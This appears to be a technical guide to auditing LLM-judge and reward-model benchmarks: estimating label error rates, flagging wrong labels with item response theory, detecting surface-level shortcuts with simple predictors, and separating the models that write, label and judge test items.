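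The formula also shows that a match of 84.5 percent between annotators and labels leaves the share of wrong labels uncertain. Suppose that figure held for the pairs of neighbouring summaries alone. If the annotators were always right, 15.5 percent of the labels would be wrong. If the annotators were right 90 percent of the time, about 7 percent of the labels would be wrong. If they were right only 84.5 percent of the time, all the labels could be right. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 66.9 percent of these pairs, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 67 to about 75 percent.

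### Using many models to find wrong labels

Large benchmarks have too many items for reviewers to read them all, but answers from many models can help reviewers decide which to read first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four test judges and reward models: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice sets of science and mathematics questions. They collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, leaving out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was nearly the same as another's.

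Low accuracy on an item is weak evidence against its label, because the item may just be hard. It is more informative to look at which models reject the label. Here are two invented items with four options each:

| Share of models that agree with the label | Hard item, correct label | Easy item, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 25% | 55% |
| Middle third | 25% | 35% |
| Strongest third | 55% | 15% |
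| All models | 35% | 35% |

The overall agreement is the same, but on the first item it rises with ability and on the second it falls.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts this into a formula. Each model has an ability *θ*. Each item has a difficulty *b*, a discrimination *a* (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*. The probability that a model agrees with the label is:

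*c* + (*d* − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model agrees with the label with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities using only the 16,300 items on which better models did at least somewhat better, since wrong labels would otherwise have made good models look worse. They then kept these estimates fixed and fitted the curve to each item separately.

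Land and Bikel fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1, which makes agreement rise with ability, and once with it forced to 0, which makes agreement fall. They flagged the item if the falling curve fit the answers better. They did not simply flag items with low estimated ceilings because the estimates were unreliable. Most were almost exactly 1, and the fit sometimes settled on a poor solution. One wrongly labelled item got a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious.

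Suppose a strong model rejects the label. The rising curve might give this answer a probability of 10 percent and the falling curve 90 percent. The answer's contribution is then ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. The item's score is the average contribution over all models, and a positive score means that the label is suspect.

#### How good the flags are

The method flagged 874 items. To measure its precision, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to check the labels. For each item, GPT-5.4 was given arguments for the label from up to three models and arguments for the main alternative from up to three. It then classed the label as correct, wrong or subjective.

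By these verdicts, excluding items that GPT-5.4 called subjective, 98 percent of the 100 most suspect labels and 95 percent of the top 200 were wrong. Of all 874 flags, 81 percent were justified, meaning that the label was wrong or the item was subjective.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, though removing it hardly changed the ranking of the items. But if strong models share a mistaken preference, GPT-5.4 probably has it too, and will confirm flags that the preference caused. Land and Bikel reviewed several hundred of the most suspect items by hand and report that GPT-5.4 found many real faults, but sometimes accepted a label when "subjective" would have been the better verdict.

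Truong and colleagues provide stronger evidence that answer patterns can expose bad questions, because people checked the questions they flagged. They used a simpler signal on nine general benchmarks. Models that answer the other questions correctly should tend to answer a sound question correctly too, so a low or negative correlation is suspicious. Experts, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, read the 50 most suspect questions in each benchmark. They confirmed that 84 percent were faulty on the benchmark where the method worked best. Many of the faults were in the automatic grading, such as a program that accepted "7" but marked "7.00" wrong.

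Both methods can flag a correct label. In their audit, Land and Bikel found positive scores for six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions written and checked by experts, and they treat all six as false alarms. On such questions, weak models guess, while strong models may all choose the same plausible wrong answer, so agreement with the label can fall as ability rises even when the label is right. A flag is therefore a reason to read the item before deciding whether to change its label.

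The method also misses many bad labels. GPT-5.4 found fault with about 3 percent of the items that weren't flagged, or roughly 550, compared with about 700 justified flags.

The elaborate statistics may not be necessary. Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject a label gave a precision of 91.5 percent in the top 200, only 3.5 points lower than the elaborate method, so a designer without a statistician could start with that count.

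### Where the wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel found three recurring causes. The most common is a construction rule that rewards something other than quality. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a very concise correct answer with a detailed flawed one to test whether style sways a judge. In some pairs, the concise answer is too short to be useful. In one, a user asks for an escargot recipe, and the "better" response is a one-sentence summary, while the "worse" one gives ingredients, quantities and an oven temperature. The method flagged 112 of the 360 items in the hard chat part of RM-Bench.

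The second cause is an error copied from an older dataset. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer key gives the total as 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. JudgeBench inherited a similar error in a calculus problem about the path of a hawk's falling prey. The original source has the correct answer, 209.1 metres, but the key for the ten-option version in MMLU-Pro is 198.7 metres. JudgeBench pairs a response that chose 198.7 with one that chose 202.7. Both are wrong, but the gold label favours the first.

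Some items have no single best answer. In one RewardBench pair, the judge must choose between two reasonable slogans for an environmental charity. In a JudgeBench pair, the task is to find the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is undefined in the real numbers but has a value in the complex numbers. The two responses differ only in which convention they follow.

JudgeBench's strict answer format also caused labeling problems, despite the second check by GPT-4o mini. In one mathematics pair, both responses correctly reach 14, which is option E, but neither writes the letter five times as asked. One omits the letter and the other writes it eight times. The label depends on how the program handled these formatting errors, and a judge that rates the two responses equally good is arguably right.

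### A reward model that agreed with the mistakes

Wrong labels can reveal which models have learned a benchmark instead of the skill it tests, because a good judge should disagree with most of them. On the judge benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78 percent of the flagged labels. Other reward models agreed with them 38 percent of the time.

Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's training data has 40 million preference pairs from public sources, which may include the benchmark items or very similar ones. Alternatively, its developers may have tuned the model and its data towards public benchmarks without training on the items. A third possibility is that the model gives higher scores to the same surface features that the labelling rules reward, although that wouldn't explain why the other five reward models don't. The developers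 haven't published the training data for this version, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

Whatever the cause, the effect on a leaderboard could be large. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that agrees with 78 percent of the wrong labels instead of 38 percent gains four points, which is often more than the gap between neighbouring models.

### Which benchmarks are near their limit

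The number of flags gives a rough idea of each benchmark's cap:

| Benchmark | Items examined | Flagged | Rough cap | Part with the most flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 86 (3.2%) | 97% | Chat and hard chat, 9% each |
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 596 (5.8%) | 94% | Hard chat, 31% |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 21 (8.4%) | 92% | Knowledge, 14% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 139 (10.0%) | 90% | Precise instructions, 21% |

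These caps assume that every flagged label is wrong and every other label is right. Some flagged labels are actually right, which would raise the caps, but the errors that weren't flagged would lower them by about as much or more.

Strong judges now score at or very near the maximum that RewardBench's wrong labels allow. Norman and colleagues measured 95.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, within two points of that rough maximum. If just 2 percent of the unflagged labels were also wrong, a perfect judge would score about 95 percent. At this level, a one-point difference between two judges is almost no evidence of which is better.

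Scores on the other two sets with available results had more room to improve when researchers tested them. On JudgeBench, o3-mini reached 80.9 percent in early 2025, about 11 points below the cap. Models have since improved so much that the best may well have closed most of that gap. On RewardBench 2, leading models in 2025 scored at least 20 points lower than on RewardBench, which put them well under 90 percent. But RewardBench 2 also has the highest share of flagged labels of the four sets, so it will stop distinguishing between good judges sooner than its low scores suggest.

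The cap on a judge's score also differs between parts of the same benchmark. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, a perfect judge might score only 79 percent, so a score of 85 percent there is suspect.

### An audit of human preference labels

A rule or program produced many of the labels in all four of these benchmarks, but labels that come directly from people also have errors. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. Researchers use its test portion to measure reward models. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited that portion in July 2026 in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*.

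Their method looks for labels that conflict with those of similar items, and it needs only one scoring model instead of a hundred:

1. For each pair of replies, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask a model which reply people preferred, and record the probability it gives to the human choice.
3. Ask again 15 times, each time showing one of the similar pairs and its label as an example.
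4. Flag the pair if the examples change that probability unusually strongly, in either direction, compared with its neighbours.

A sharp fall suggests people made the opposite choice in similar cases. A sharp rise usually means the model gave the human choice a very low probability before it was shown any examples.

The method flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and confirmed 191 errors. In one of these, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. The human label favours a reply that suggests trying to drive first as a test, over one that recommends a bus or a taxi.

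Other cases are less clear. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the checks, and these two and the original model all gave the same verdict on only 48 percent of the pairs. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38 of these. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong.

Three other models were asked to choose the better reply, and their choices differed from the human label on 73 to 83 percent of the 191 errors, compared with about 37 percent of the whole test portion. On the 38 unanimous errors, the figure was 87 to 95 percent. Song and colleagues conclude that the benchmark penalises models for choosing the better reply. This is convincing for cases like the drunk driver, but no person rechecked the labels, and language models may have preferences in common that the original annotators didn't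 share. Many people might still defend some of the choices counted as errors.

The audit also doesn't show how many labels are wrong in total. Gemini also disputed the labels of 18.4 percent of randomly chosen pairs. If it was right every time, a perfect judge would score around 82 percent on this test. If only a fifth of those verdicts would survive a unanimous vote, as with the 191, a perfect judge would score around 96 percent. The confirmed errors hardly affect average scores. A model that Song and colleagues trained scored 68.5 percent on the original test portion and 69.2 percent on a version with repaired labels.

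### Removing the hardest items

Another way to deal with wrong labels is to delete the items most likely to have them. The published version of *RankJudge* leaves out the hardest 5 percent of its conversation pairs, as measured by Bradley–Terry ratings.

One test set had 703 pairs left after automatic checks and the removal of pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong. Its designers read a random 120 of them and judged 17 faulty, either because the label was wrong or because the flaw could belong to more than one type. Most of the faulty pairs were among the hardest. The designers deleted all 17, and then another 34 pairs with the highest difficulty ratings.

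They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on equal numbers of pairs from three levels of difficulty and tested it on pairs that had passed the audit. The model scored more than twice as high when trained on the easiest pairs as when trained on the hardest. Wrong labels would explain this, but so would hard pairs being too difficult for a small model to learn from. The test pairs were also probably easier than average, since the faulty pairs removed by the audit were mostly hard.

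Such pairs can be hard because their labels are wrong or because judges are bad at them, so deleting them can remove correctly labeled pairs. If strong judges share a weakness, the pairs that reveal it will have the highest difficulty ratings, and deleting them hides the weakness and raises the judges' scores. For example, a judge that is right on 600 of 686 pairs scores 87.5 percent. If it missed all 34 of the hardest pairs, deleting them raises its score to 92 percent. A new judge that could handle those pairs would get no credit for them.

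The types of pairs the designers lost support both readings. In 23 of the 34, the flaw was that the assistant guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. This could be a real weakness of current judges. But 11 of the 17 pairs that people had found faulty were also of this type, although it made up only about a fifth of the 703 pairs. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification is often debatable, so bad labels probably explain many of the 23.

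Land and Bikel's audit also supports the view that items every model misses tend to have bad labels. In their benchmarks, every general-purpose model rejected the label on 27 items. They read these and found 22 wrong labels, five items without a clear answer, and none that was merely hard. However, many of the 27 came from RM-Bench's overly concise answers, and the GPQA questions show that strong models can be wrong on the same question.

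*RankJudge* acknowledges that the hardest pairs are the most useful for separating strong judges, but reports that the top ten judges stay in the same order when the 34 pairs are kept. This supports the current ranking, but pairs that almost no judge gets right can't change a ranking much, whatever the reason for the misses.

Deleting 34 pairs also does little to clean the rest. At the sample's rate of 14 percent, about 80 of the 583 unread pairs would be faulty. Even if all 34 deleted pairs were among them, nearly 50 would remain in the published set of 652. The designers had already read 120 pairs, so with modest extra effort they could have read these 34 and kept the sound ones.

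### An audit procedure

1. **Read a random sample before release.** Have at least two people label about 200 items without seeing the gold labels. Report their agreement with each other and with the labels, separately for each task and aspect. If 5 percent of the labels turn out to be wrong, the margin of error is three points.
2. **Publish the estimated cap.** Give it for each part of the benchmark, next to the judges' scores.
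3. **Collect answers from many different models.** Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones. Fewer can still help. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision in the top 100 fell from 98 percent with all 114 models to 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with seven.
4. **Rank the items by how strongly the best models reject the label.** Add the items that every model missed and those on which the models split evenly, since a statistical fit may leave them out.
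5. **Let a language model make the first pass.** Give it the best arguments for both answers and ask for a short reason. On 100 GSM8K questions, 98 percent of the faults that OpenAI's o1 reported to Truong and colleagues were real, though most were simple grading errors. A person should make the final decision.
6. **Mix in unflagged items.** Reviewers who know that an item is suspect will find more wrong with it. A random group of unflagged items also shows how many errors the flags miss.
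7. **Correct, remove or keep.** Correct a label if the right answer is clear, and remove the item if no answer is. Keep items that are hard but sound. If the error came from an older dataset or a template, check every other item from the same origin. One misread fraction in RM-Bench produced four wrong labels.
8. **Release a new version and rescore the judges on both.** List every change with its reason. Report how often each judge agreed with the labels that turned out to be wrong, and look for contamination in any judge that did so unusually often.
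9. **Repeat the audit when stronger judges appear.** Truong and colleagues suggest updating the panel of models every three months. A label that weak judges accepted may look doubtful once better ones reject it.

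## Checking that the set cannot be passed without judging quality

A label can be correct and still be easy to guess without judging quality. Suppose half of the summaries in a test set contain a factual error, and the model that added the errors also made those summaries slightly longer. A program that counts words will then pass the test, so a high score doesn't show that a judge checked any facts. A designer can look for such shortcuts by seeing how well a program that can't assess quality scores on the test.

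### Metrics with part of the task hidden

An earlier form of this test comes from machine translation, where Perrella and colleagues (2024) trained *sentinel metrics*, which score translations without some of the information the task requires. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three that were included in the 2024 edition of a yearly comparison of translation metrics. One computes its score from only the translation, another from only the source sentence, and the third from only a human reference translation. All three were trained on human ratings of earlier translations.

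The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't tell a good translation from a bad one, though it can learn which sentences are hard to translate. A later version, published on the page *Translation Difficulty Estimators*, scores "Please sign the form" at 0.56 and a sentence about spilling the beans at −0.08, each from the source sentence alone.

Sentinels should rank near the bottom. The source-only sentinel ranked 25th under three of the four ways of scoring metrics, but 13th under the fourth. The fourth presumably compares translations of different sentences, so a metric can score better by identifying which sentences are hard to translate. The translation-only sentinel ranked between sixth and 16th. This is less worrying because a clumsy translation is often a bad one, but this sentinel can't detect a fluent translation of the wrong sentence.

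For a judge benchmark, the equivalent is to hide the article or the prompt from the judge. RewardBench's safety part shows why this is worth trying. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) lists 490 pairs with prompts that a chatbot should refuse and 250 with prompts that only look alarming. A judge that always chose the refusal, without reading the prompt, would be right on up to 66 percent of them.

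### Programs that read only the surface

Chen and colleagues, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), give the program even less to work with. They use three surface-only predictors, none of which receives the prompt or any evidence:

- The first counts words.
- The second uses ten numbers, including counts of punctuation marks and line breaks and the rates of digits, capital letters and hedging words such as "may".
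- The third uses runs of three to five characters.

Each predictor is a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns such features into a probability. It learns from four fifths of a benchmark's labels and predicts the remaining fifth, repeating this until it has predicted every item. Items from the same document stay in the same fifth, because a predictor could otherwise identify the document and reuse its label. Chen and colleagues also retrain each predictor on shuffled labels. If it still beats chance, the procedure itself is leaking answers.

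Comparing the three predictors helps to locate a shortcut. If counting words is enough, the problem is length. If only the third predictor succeeds, the cause may be a recurring phrase. An obvious candidate in RewardBench is the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," which Lambert and colleagues inserted as the worse response to harmless prompts that no model had refused. However, the third predictor can also pick up some meaning, since runs of three to five characters include short words such as "not".

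#### Single responses and pairs

A predictor can work in *per-item* mode, where it predicts the label of a single response, or in *paired* mode, where it predicts which of two responses is better.

A predictor given single responses can perform very differently from one given pairs. Suppose the better response in every pair is 10 percent shorter than the worse one, and responses range from 50 to 1,000 words. The length of a single response is then little help in predicting whether it is the better one, but a predictor given both can be right every time by choosing the shorter. The reverse can happen if responses about cooking mostly have high ratings and responses about law mostly have low ones. A predictor can then guess a single response's rating from its topic, but the topic won't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt. A designer should therefore test the predictor on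 responses presented the way judges will receive them, singly or in pairs.

#### Validation power

Chen and colleagues define a benchmark's *validation power* as the human ceiling minus the result of the best surface-only predictor:

validation power = people's agreement with the labels − the best surface-only predictor's agreement with the labels

Both terms must use the same mode and be corrected for chance. If validation power is near zero, a program that reads only surface features does as well as people, so a judge's score can't show whether the judge used anything beyond those features.

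Chen and colleagues don't report human ceilings for the public benchmarks, so they can't give validation power figures for those benchmarks. A rough estimate for MT-Bench is about 0.27. People agreed with one another 81 percent of the time when ties were excluded, which is a kappa of 0.62, and the best paired predictor reached 0.35. Agreement between two people isn't a strict ceiling, though, since GPT-4 agreed with the human votes even more often.

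### How guessable the public benchmarks are

These are the best results of the surface-only predictors:

| Benchmark | Basis of the labels | Per-item kappa | Paired kappa | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | how the pair was made | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | how the pair was made | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | how the pair was made | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
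| HelpSteer2 | human ratings | 0.068 | – | – |
| MT-Bench | human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |

By comparison, the same predictors were right on 99.6 percent of pairs in another dataset by some of the same researchers, where the better responses all fall within a narrow range of lengths.

Chen and colleagues argue that the public benchmarks look sound in the per-item results and that the problem shows up in the paired results. But they compare per-item kappas with paired percentages. When half of the responses are the better ones, a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy of 65 percent. Measured by accuracy, the predictors did better on single responses than on pairs, both on RewardBench (65 versus 62 percent) and on RM-Bench (61 versus 55 percent).

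The paired figures for these two benchmarks are therefore too low. A program could run the per-item predictor on both responses, choose the one labeled "better", and flip a coin if the labels match. When they match, exactly one of the two labels is right, and the coin flip is also right half the time. So the program's expected accuracy on pairs equals the predictor's accuracy on single responses, which is about 61 percent on RM-Bench, not 54.7.

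Even so, surface cues can't explain the scores of the best judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 95.6 percent of RewardBench pairs correctly. If all its errors were among the 37.6 percent of pairs that the paired predictor got wrong, it would still be right on 88 percent of those. Surface cues matter more for weak judges and for small score differences between strong ones.

The predictors also had an advantage over an ordinary judge because they learned from the benchmark's own labels. When Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on one benchmark and tested it on another, kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11 in the two cases where the labels were compatible. Each benchmark seems to have its own shortcuts. A judge that has never trained on similar data scores higher because of these shortcuts only if its biases happen to match them, and it scores lower if its biases oppose them.

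### How RewardBench came to favour short answers

According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench was meant to remove the advantage of long answers by requiring the better response to be no longer than the worse one. They found that it favors short answers instead. The better response is longer in only 40.3 percent of pairs, so a rule that always chooses the shorter response is right 59.7 percent of the time.

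The requirement can't have applied to the whole set, since the better response is still the longer one in two of every five pairs. Lambert and colleagues describe a narrower control for one subset of 95 pairs, for which they chose two models whose responses had nearly the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). They also measured average lengths in every subset. Similar averages don't guarantee similar lengths within a pair, and the 95-pair subset is only 3 percent of the set.

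The 59.7 percent may also slightly overstate the rule's success rate. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so any pairs of equal length must count as successes. The set may include such pairs, because a third of it consists of computer programs paired with buggy versions, and many of these pairs differ by only one or two tokens.

Part of the bias probably comes from the 447 mathematics pairs. *AceMath* (2024) explains that a person wrote the correct solution in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, and that human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. The safety pairs may add to the bias, because a refusal is often shorter than a harmful answer.

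*AceMath* suggests that the difference in style may partly explain why models score above 95 percent on these mathematics pairs. A later test, RewardMATH, has GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution and presents it alongside nine incorrect ones. Most reward models picked the correct solution about 30 percent of the time or less. But picking one solution out of ten is much harder than picking one out of two, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

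The better response has to be the shorter one in half of the pairs within each task, because balancing length only across the whole set can still leave a shortcut. If short answers win in mathematics and long ones win in chat, a predictor can use digits to identify the mathematics pairs and apply a different length rule to each task.

### Crossing content with style

A designer can deliberately vary style independently of the label instead of trying to remove differences in style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code.

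Each prompt has a correct and a wrong response. For general knowledge, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted factual errors. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and took one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o's answers tend to be long, with headings and lists, so they had it make a second version without the formatting, and then a third that summarised the second. Three versions of each response give nine pairs per prompt:

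| Correct response | Wrong response: concise | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

A rule that always chooses the more elaborate response gets all three easy pairs right and all three hard pairs wrong. It guesses on the normal pairs, so its average accuracy is 50 percent. The separate accuracies for easy, normal and hard pairs also show how much a judge relies on style, and later work such as *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses all three.

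In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a vague clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's. In 2024, even leading reward models scored as low as 46.6 percent on hard pairs, below chance.

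Even with the crossing, a judge can use some shortcuts. Wrong detailed answers to the general-knowledge prompts average 406 tokens and correct ones 351, so length is still a clue to which response is correct when both have the same style. In the safety part, a judge that always chooses the refusal is right on 284 of 441 prompts, whatever the style. The method can also create wrong labels, because some concise answers are too short to be useful, as Land and Bikel found.

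Chen and colleagues attribute RM-Bench's low paired figure, 54.7 percent, to the crossing and recommend that others use crossing too. However, they tested 3,981 pairs, which is three per prompt rather than the nine that crossing produces. They probably used only the normal pairs, in which both responses have the same style. If so, the figure reflects how similar the two responses are and is not evidence about the effect of crossing. The arithmetic of the nine pairs is still a good argument for crossing.

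### When people prefer longer answers

Chen and colleagues expected human labels to be harder to guess than labels that follow from how a pair was made. HelpSteer2's human ratings fit this prediction, but MT-Bench's human votes were the easiest of all to guess in paired mode. Chen and colleagues say their theory may be incomplete, or people's preferences may largely be a preference for length, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

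Other evidence suggests that people favour length and polish. PRIMEAPE's annotators chose the longer response more than half the time, and Land and Bikel cite several studies in which preference labels reflected surface features too much and factual accuracy too little.

If people prefer longer answers, a judge that predicts their votes should prefer them too, so the shortcut of favoring length is part of what the benchmark measures. It becomes a fault when the designer presents the votes as a measure of accuracy, or when users want a judge that ignores padding.

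MT-Bench's results may also have a simpler explanation. Its six models differed widely in quality, and the better ones may have written longer and better formatted answers. A surface-only predictor could then succeed because length and formatting indicate the stronger model, even if no voter cared about length. Testing the predictor only on pairs from models of similar quality could separate these explanations. An editor could also shorten the longer answers without removing information, and people could then vote again.

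### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

The tests so far examine the benchmark. A designer can also test whether a judge responds to quality, by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes. This requires two kinds of edit. For example, take the invented claim "In one town, the new timetable may have reduced waiting times for some passengers":

| Edit | Result | Should the verdict change? |
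|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | "some passengers" becomes "all passengers" | yes |
| Greater certainty | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | yes |
| New word order | "in one town" moves to the end | no |

*Stability* is the share of harmless edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. *Sensitivity* is the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has a stability of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges average 0.5 across the two measures, so a single combined score would not distinguish them.

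Chen and colleagues applied this test to scientific claims that overstate their evidence. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three annotators who didn't know which sentence was the original then decided whether one of the two claimed more than the evidence supported. Pairs of annotators agreed 85 percent of the time on average over 478 items. The final test set had 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

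The judges graded each claim on a scale, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off. They set the cut-off separately for each judge, so that its stability was at least 0.90:

| Judge | Stability | Sensitivity | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
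| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of meaningful ones. A judge can therefore look reliable in stability tests and still miss most meaningful edits.

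Judges reacted more often to wider scope (0.383) than to greater certainty (0.262). All seven judges showed this difference, though for one it was only 0.003. Removing a hedge such as "may" was the hardest edit to detect, with a sensitivity of 0.210. This may be because a deleted word leaves no trace in the text, while a stronger word such as "all" is visible.

#### Limits of the experiment

The stability figure doesn't cover length, the best-known bias, because the researchers dropped the two kinds of edit that lengthened the text. These were among five kinds meant to be harmless, but the annotators agreed too little on whether they were. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator still often held that describing something more precisely changes the claim.

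The sensitivity figures have weaknesses too. Sensitivity counts any change of verdict, even one in favour of the exaggerated claim. Some judges also gave coarse grades, and GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, so a judge may have detected a change that its grades could not express. All seven judges are small or low-cost models, all the sentences are in English, and the test covers only one kind of fault. The test is therefore weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026, or about how judges assess coherence.

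Chen and colleagues have not run several planned parts of their study. The abstract states that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and certainty in opposite ways, but according to the body of the paper, nobody has measured this. They have yet to test whether combining several judges, or several verdicts from one judge, raises stability without raising sensitivity. They also haven't had people relabel their own guessable dataset, which would show how much such a set inflates a judge's accuracy. They suggest that guessable benchmarks are why nobody had noticed the judges' low sensitivity, but they haven't tested this, because the public sets don't record which pairs differ in scope or certainty.

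#### Harmless edits in an error series

An error series, such as the one in the SummEval rebuild, contains only edits that add errors, with no harmless edits for comparison. Each summary has had one more round of editing by o1 than the one before, so a judge that lowers its score for signs of o1's editing would order the series correctly without recognising any errors. To rule this out, a designer can have o1 also make harmless edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and check that the judge's scores stay about the same.

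### Separating the models that write, label and judge

Language models can write the texts of a benchmark, label or check them, and serve as the judges being tested. Shortcuts and unfair advantages can arise when one model or model family has more than one of these roles.

A judge may favour texts written by models from its own family, as happened in most of the PRIMEAPE pairings where the judge and writer were related. It may also find flaws more easily if it planted them, or less easily if it made them by mistake.

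If a model sets the labels, a judge from the same family gets credit for sharing its errors. OpenAI's models had all three roles in the SummEval rebuild. GPT-4o came only fifth on the ratings, so any advantage was too small to put it first, but its rank with independent labels is unknown.

A model that only filters the items can also distort a test set. In an early version of their pipeline, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if a checking model classified the new sentence as claiming more. The model rejected a whole group of 12 verified edits that increased certainty. Each time, it identified the change but labeled it unimportant. In a later, larger count, the checking model detected 24.1 percent of scope edits and 8.8 percent of certainty edits. A set filtered this way keeps mainly the changes that models already detect, so judges look more sensitive than they are. Chen and colleagues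 now record the model's verdict but let people decide which edits to keep.

If different writers produce the good and bad texts, a program can guess the label by recognising a writer's style, even if none of the writers is a judge. In two of RewardBench's safety subsets, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Mistral 7B wrote the harmful responses. Similarly, for RM-Bench's harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

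Chen and colleagues use a different model family for each of writing, checking and judging, and have people assign the labels. Choosing models from different developers is safer than choosing models with different names, because one company's models often share training data. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. When a single writer can't supply all the good and bad texts, two writers can each produce both kinds, so that the writer no longer predicts the label. RM-Bench uses the same kind of crossing for styles.

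A public benchmark can't exclude every related judge, because its users will want to test the leading models, but it can mark the related judges in the results.

### A checklist for shortcuts

1. **Record where everything came from.** For each text, publish the model that wrote it, the prompt, any later edits and the basis of the label. Others can then look for shortcuts that the designer missed.
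2. **Try simple rules first.** Always choose the longer response, the shorter one, the one with more formatting, or the refusal. Report the results for each task as well as for the whole set.
3. **Train surface-only predictors.** Use the mode in which judges will take the test, keep all texts from one source together, and repeat the training with shuffled labels. In paired mode, also try combining two per-item predictions.
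4. **Hide the source or prompt from a capable judge.** If its score hardly falls, find out how it is choosing.
5. **Print three numbers together.** These are the judge's result, the best surface-only result and the agreement between people, all on the same measure and with margins of error.
6. **Repair the set and test it again.** Match the two texts in each pair for style, or cross style with quality. Don't simply delete the items that the predictor gets right, because the opposite shortcut would then work on the rest.
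7. **Report the hard part separately.** Give each judge's accuracy on the items that the surface-only predictor gets wrong. If that accuracy is much lower than on the other items, the judge may be relying on the same cues.
8. **Include harmless edits.** The model that adds the errors should make these too. Have people confirm that they are harmless, and report stability and sensitivity side by side.
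9. **Separate the roles.** Use different developers' models for writing, checking and judging, and let people decide which items to keep. Mark any judge that is related to a model with another role.
10. **Identify each judge exactly.** Services that pass requests on to several hosts may run differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Chen and colleagues fixed the host for each judge and repeated any request that had gone elsewhere.

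## Checking that the results carry over to use

A test set with correct labels and no shortcuts can still favour the wrong judge, because its texts may differ from those the judge will see in use. When Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on three benchmarks, judges' ranks differed by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Some of that difference is chance, since judges in the middle of such rankings are often almost tied. But a high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high rank elsewhere, so a designer also has to compare benchmark results with results in use.

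### Comparing systems that are close in quality

Developers often use an LLM judge to check whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the last. Many rely on a ready-made evaluator such as AlpacaEval, which combines a set of prompts, a judge and a reference model. The judge compares each system's answers with the reference model's, and the system's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. To show that such an evaluator works, its designers usually compare its ranking of many systems with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For AlpacaEval, the reported Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.98.

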